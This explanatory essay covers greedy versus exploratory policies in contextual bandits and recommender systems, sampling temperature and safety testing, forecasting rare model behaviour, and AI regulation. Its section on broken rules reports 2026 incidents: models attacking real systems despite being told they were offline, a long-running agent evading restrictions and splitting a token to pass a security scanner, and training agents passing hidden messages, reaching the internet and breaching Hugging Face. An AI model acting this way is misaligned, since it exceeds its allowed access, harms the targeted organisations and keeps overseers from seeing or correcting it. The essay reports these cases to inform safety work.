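An agent can sometimes learn by always choosing the action that looks best, because differences between users lead it to try every action. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a greedy agent like this. The agent describes each user by a list of numbers $X$ and predicts each action's reward as a weighted sum of those numbers.

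Suppose refunds work better than store credit for expensive orders and worse for cheap ones. An agent with inaccurate estimates of how well each works will set the price cutoff in the wrong place, but it will still offer refunds to some customers and store credit to others. The results improve both estimates and move the cutoff.

This works if users vary enough. Bastani and colleagues require a positive number $\lambda_0$ such that, for every direction $u$,

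$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ keeps only the users on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least. So wherever the agent draws the boundary between its two actions, each side must contain a varied group of users. Under this condition and standard assumptions, the greedy agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows only logarithmically with the number of users, which is the best possible rate. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) later found that, with diverse enough data, a greedy algorithm almost matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve on the same problem.

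The condition fails if one action can be better or worse for everyone by the same amount. To represent such a difference, the agent needs a feature that is 1 for every user, and a boundary based on that feature puts everyone on the same side. The refund example is such a case, so a greedy agent could keep underrating refunds forever.

The proof also covers only two actions. If there are more than two, or too little variety, a greedy agent is exposed to the hot stove effect. It is more likely to succeed when outcomes are less noisy, there are fewer actions, and it starts with more random trials of each action.

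Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploring and checks whether the data on each action remain varied enough. If not, it switches to an algorithm that explores. In 1,000 simulated runs with enough variety, it never switched. Without enough variety, it switched in 69 runs when other algorithms had accurate prior information and in 139 when they did not. It performed best in both cases, while the purely greedy agent did very poorly on average because it got stuck in some runs.

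The evidence from real data is more favourable to greedy choice than the theory might suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of exploring ones on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. But in their own tests on medical data, the greedy agent got stuck on a worse policy on one dataset of fetal heart recordings. On another, about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it never prescribed the high dose, which very few patients needed. It still had the best overall score, because the test counted every wrong dose equally and ended before the gains from exploration could outweigh the losses. It would have done badly if mistakes with high-dose patients had counted for more.

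A greedy log is also hard to reuse for evaluating other policies, since every action not taken has a propensity of zero.

### Exploration in large recommender systems

Live recommender systems, which choose videos or posts for users, provide measurements of exploration. Ordinary A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions, often show no difference or lower engagement with exploration. Both groups share one catalogue, so when exploration in one group turns up a good video, the other group benefits too.

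In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this by splitting the videos as well as the users on a large short-video platform. In one arm, the system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Over three months, 48% to 54% more videos in that arm reached each of three thresholds, which ranged from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions. These counts excluded interactions from the period when a video had extra exposure, so the successful videos had kept attracting viewers after that exposure ended.

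Splitting the catalogue has side effects, however. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a test in which every arm used the same policy but had a different share of the creators. Viewing time for exploration content was 12% lower in the arm with 10% of creators, and 30% lower in the arm with 2%, than in the arm with 70%. Su and colleagues' two arms had equal shares, so this effect can't by itself explain the difference between them, but the gain could differ with a full catalogue.

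Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, measured the effect of fresh content at Pinterest by withholding all new content from one group of users. They removed an equal amount of randomly chosen content from the comparison group to keep the catalogues the same size. The long-term benefits of fresh content outweighed the short-term losses from exploring it. The gain in successful sessions from fresh content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. The number of content providers with a substantial share of engagement rose by 99%.

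Deliberate exploration accounted for only part of this. Pinterest's models tended to underestimate new content, partly because they relied on past engagement, which new items lack. Correcting that bias makes new items appear more often without random choice. On one part of the site, better inputs to the ranking model raised engagement with little-seen content by 18.5%. A bonus for items with few views added 3.1%, and a more sophisticated version added a further 5.3%.

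Pinterest also limits which items it explores. It starts with those that look most promising. It stops giving an item extra exposure once the item has proved popular, or once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement is too low. In search, an item gets the bonus only if it is relevant enough to the query. The shop could similarly stop its refund trial early if even the top of the interval for refunds fell below 60%.

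*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) examines when more novelty stops being useful to users, which can happen before the usual performance measures collapse. Recommender systems have more reason to keep exploring than the shop does, because new items arrive every day. Once the shop knows which of its two offers is better, it benefits from further trials only if its customers or its terms change.

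## Whether to keep or suppress deviation in deployment

The shop could also decide that its agent should never deviate. It would fix one offer for each kind of complaint, set the temperature to zero and accept learning less. Weighing the drawbacks and benefits of one trial doesn't settle this choice, because deviations may help answer questions that nobody has asked yet and may harm people who never agreed to take part.

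### What a fixed policy can't show

A log without refunds can't show how well refunds would work, so an agent that dropped them after an unlucky start can't discover its mistake. With a fixed policy, the shop also misses some changes in the world. It would notice if customers tired of store credit, because satisfaction would fall, but nothing in the log would change if refunds became more popular. Suppose refunds have long satisfied 50% of customers, and the rate rises to 70% this month. If the agent gave about 100 refunds a month, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so the rise would be obvious.

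Deviation can also stop every copy of an agent from failing in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and the agent's usual offer is wrong for the 1,000 customers who complain about it. Under a fixed policy, they all get that offer. If each copy had a 10% chance of making the right offer, about 100 customers would get it, and the shop would see what works. With a 1% chance, about 990 customers would still get the wrong offer, so rare deviations give little protection. Using a second model might help more, because copies of one model share its misconceptions. However, developers can recognise and reproduce identical failures more easily.

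### Scale, consent and audit

An agent that takes 100 million actions a day will take a one-in-a-million action about 100 times a day. Testers who tried 10,000 cases would have only a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the action permanently deletes a customer's records, the company can't restore them by learning from the mistake.

But scale also makes broad exploration unnecessary. A company whose agent takes 100 million actions a day and explores in one of every 100,000 gets 1,000 deviations daily, enough to estimate a satisfaction rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. It can limit these deviations to a few harmless actions and block the deletion entirely. A small shop has to explore at a much higher rate to learn as much.

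A customer who gets an unusual offer has taken part in an experiment without being asked. The shop could reply that it doesn't know which offer is better, so customers who get the usual one are also subject to an untested policy. That is a reasonable defence for store credit and refunds, but a weak one for medical advice. Another objection is that customers can't avoid a random draw they don't know about, while they can find out about a standing policy and shop elsewhere.

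Users who let a company use their conversations as data have not necessarily agreed to let it vary the replies they get. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown faults from users' responses, in conversations where users' settings allow it. The shop could tell customers about the trial and let them opt out. The results would then apply only to customers who stayed in, and letting customers opt out would not protect people outside the conversation who are affected by the agent's actions.

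Auditors have a reason to prefer a fixed policy, because they want to rerun a disputed case and get the same answer. Greedy decoding alone doesn't make a case reproducible, so even a deterministic agent needs the records that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends developers keep for investigators: activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. A fixed policy does make it easier to show that the shop treats customers equally. If the agent chooses at random, the shop can only show that two customers had the same chance of a refund.

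### Is an agent safe at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding makes an agent always take its first choice, even when that choice is wrong. Suppose 98% of requests are ordinary, and a sampling agent makes a mistake on 1% of them. The other 2% are confusing, and it makes the same mistake on 60% of those. Its overall error rate is 2.2%. With greedy decoding, the agent handles every ordinary request correctly and every confusing one incorrectly, so its error rate is 2.0%. But customers with confusing requests lose the 40% chance of success they had on a second try.

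Programming tests also show little difference between greedy decoding and sampling. *EVALOOOP* (2025) had 13 models repeatedly write code and summarise it, for up to ten rounds per task. The models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

The safety evidence somewhat favours low temperatures. In *SafeChain* (2025), one reasoning model's safety score fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, so the model was far from safe even at the lower temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined prompts that models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2.0, much higher than usual, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the models' sampled answers to these prompts were harmful. That rate is low for one user, but 100 million such prompts a day would produce about a million harmful answers daily.

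*Refusal-Gated Decoding* proposes a compromise. The method generates the first few words of the greedy answer and, if they indicate a refusal, returns them instead of sampling. Randomness is then less likely to turn a refusal into a harmful answer, while other replies can still vary.

*Stochastic CHAOS* points out that greedy decoding can also make tests misleading, because it hides every harmful output that isn't the model's top choice. Suppose that in some situation the support agent has a 45% chance of revealing another customer's address. A thousand greedy tests would show no leaks, while a thousand sampled tests would show about 450. In deployment, a slightly longer memory might raise the log-odds by 0.3 and the probability to 52%. The greedy agent would then reveal the address every time. Developers should therefore sample during testing even if the deployed agent uses greedy decoding.

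### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some behaviour is too rare to appear even in sampled tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict it from small samples. For each prompt $i$, they measure the probability $p_i$ that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If users send $n$ prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

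Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest test prompts, then extend the curve. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-2}$, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-1}$, or 10%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 32%.

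The forecasting experiments mainly used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude models from 2024. Most read the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model instead of sampling until the text appeared. For misuse, 86% of forecasts made from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 prompts. Forecasts of the riskiest prompt's probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they can make a model look safe to release.

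The forecast depends heavily on ten prompts, and it assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. It also needs each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour to be strictly between 0 and 1. With greedy decoding, each prompt either always produces the behaviour or never does, so a test that records only the outputs may provide nothing to extrapolate from.

Developers may also want to see what a rare behaviour looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until there are enough real examples, then training a copy of the model on them. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, each real example would take about a million samples.

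### What companies learned from broken rules

The arguments for deviation don't extend to breaches, but when an agent breaks a rule, its developers can still learn about the agent and its safeguards. Several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show how much the developers learned and how late they learned it.

In a September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Some of this behaviour doesn't look rare. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of another incident. A third model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried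 on in most of Anthropic's reruns. Stopping may therefore have been the deviation, and setting the temperature to zero might have removed it.

Reruns also helped explain the attacks. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems the task covered immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of runs. When three of the model's turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

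Outsiders contributed to these discoveries. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and urged other laboratories to review their own records. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

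OpenAI had earlier paused internal use of a model that worked unattended for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model got around its restrictions to post a result for a public contest on GitHub, although it had been told to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI turned such failures into tests and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Others also learned from the breach, and several later record-setting entries in the contest used the model's method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

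In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July, the agents made use of their discoveries faster than the company did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training began leaving each other messages in a software storage system in May. They also used the system to reach the internet and told one another how. A team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant the activity was, and their repairs erased the messages. Agents rebuilt the message board within days and went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19. The company later found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced them.

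In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that learning from incidents can work when developers find the underlying problem, but that a developer who keeps patching individual failures is "sitting on a time bomb". Two newer Claude models still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the simulated incident, down from 80%.

The public often learns of incidents late and in little detail. In September, OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four more incidents, including two it had rated as critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that many public accounts contain too little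 information to grade easily. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents (Fortune, 2026). In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, and the most severe within two.

### Limiting deviation without ending it

The shop can limit variation in the agent's behaviour to actions that staff have already checked. Code picks at random between a refund and store credit, and the agent makes every other choice as consistently as it can. This gives the log known propensities for both offers, but the shop learns nothing about options that staff never considered, such as sending a replacement by courier. Checking actions one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. OpenAI's long-running model got an access token past a security scanner by splitting the token into two fragments and joining them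 later. OpenAI warns that each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result.

In shadow running, a new policy receives copies of real complaints, but customers see only the old policy's replies. The shop can count how often the new policy would offer a refund or break a rule. Breaches are easier to assess this way than permitted offers, because staff can often recognise a breach from the action alone, while the value of a refund depends on how the customer reacts. Once the two policies differ, the customer is answering something the new policy didn't write. If they differ at 5% of steps, they will agree throughout only 13% of 40-step conversations. The shop must also simulate the new policy's tools, or the new policy might issue real refunds.

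Developers can instead try alternatives in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's working environment, or replay recorded cases. OpenAI replayed a small set of its failures with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It cautioned that a replay may not reproduce the original action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A single replay without the misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a change has worked. An action with a 30% chance of happening will be absent from 70% of single replays even when nothing has changed, and developers would need nine replays to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

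Sandboxes can also leak, as both companies discovered, and isolation doesn't help when the task requires real access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Models may also behave differently in a sealed sandbox if they recognise it as one. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

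A limited release, such as OpenAI's monitored internal use, produces real outcomes and puts fewer people at risk. But employees may use an agent differently from customers, and a one-in-a-million action will probably not appear in a small release.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act addresses one danger of learning in deployment, feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate these loops or reduce them as far as possible, and take measures against any that remain. An agent that screens job applicants would create such a loop if a few bad hires led it to reject a whole group, as in the hot stove effect. Some controlled deviation might help to prevent this. The article also requires consistent accuracy and robustness,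 but this doesn't mean giving identical answers every time.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Whether the rules cover an existing agent that retrains every few hours could therefore depend on which updates count as significant. The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk.

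The Act also provides for monitoring after release. According to Recital 155 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer), this should help providers deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The 2024 version of the guidance includes "continuous learning", in which software updates the model automatically, and calls for the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria before making a change. The guidance is not binding, but a 2022 law provides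 the legal basis for such plans.

An FDA plan covers changes to the device, not random choices by a device that stays the same. If a maker wanted its software to choose at random between two treatment recommendations, its original application would have to show that this was safe. The maker could use a plan to get authorisation in advance for the software to learn from the results and begin to favour one recommendation.
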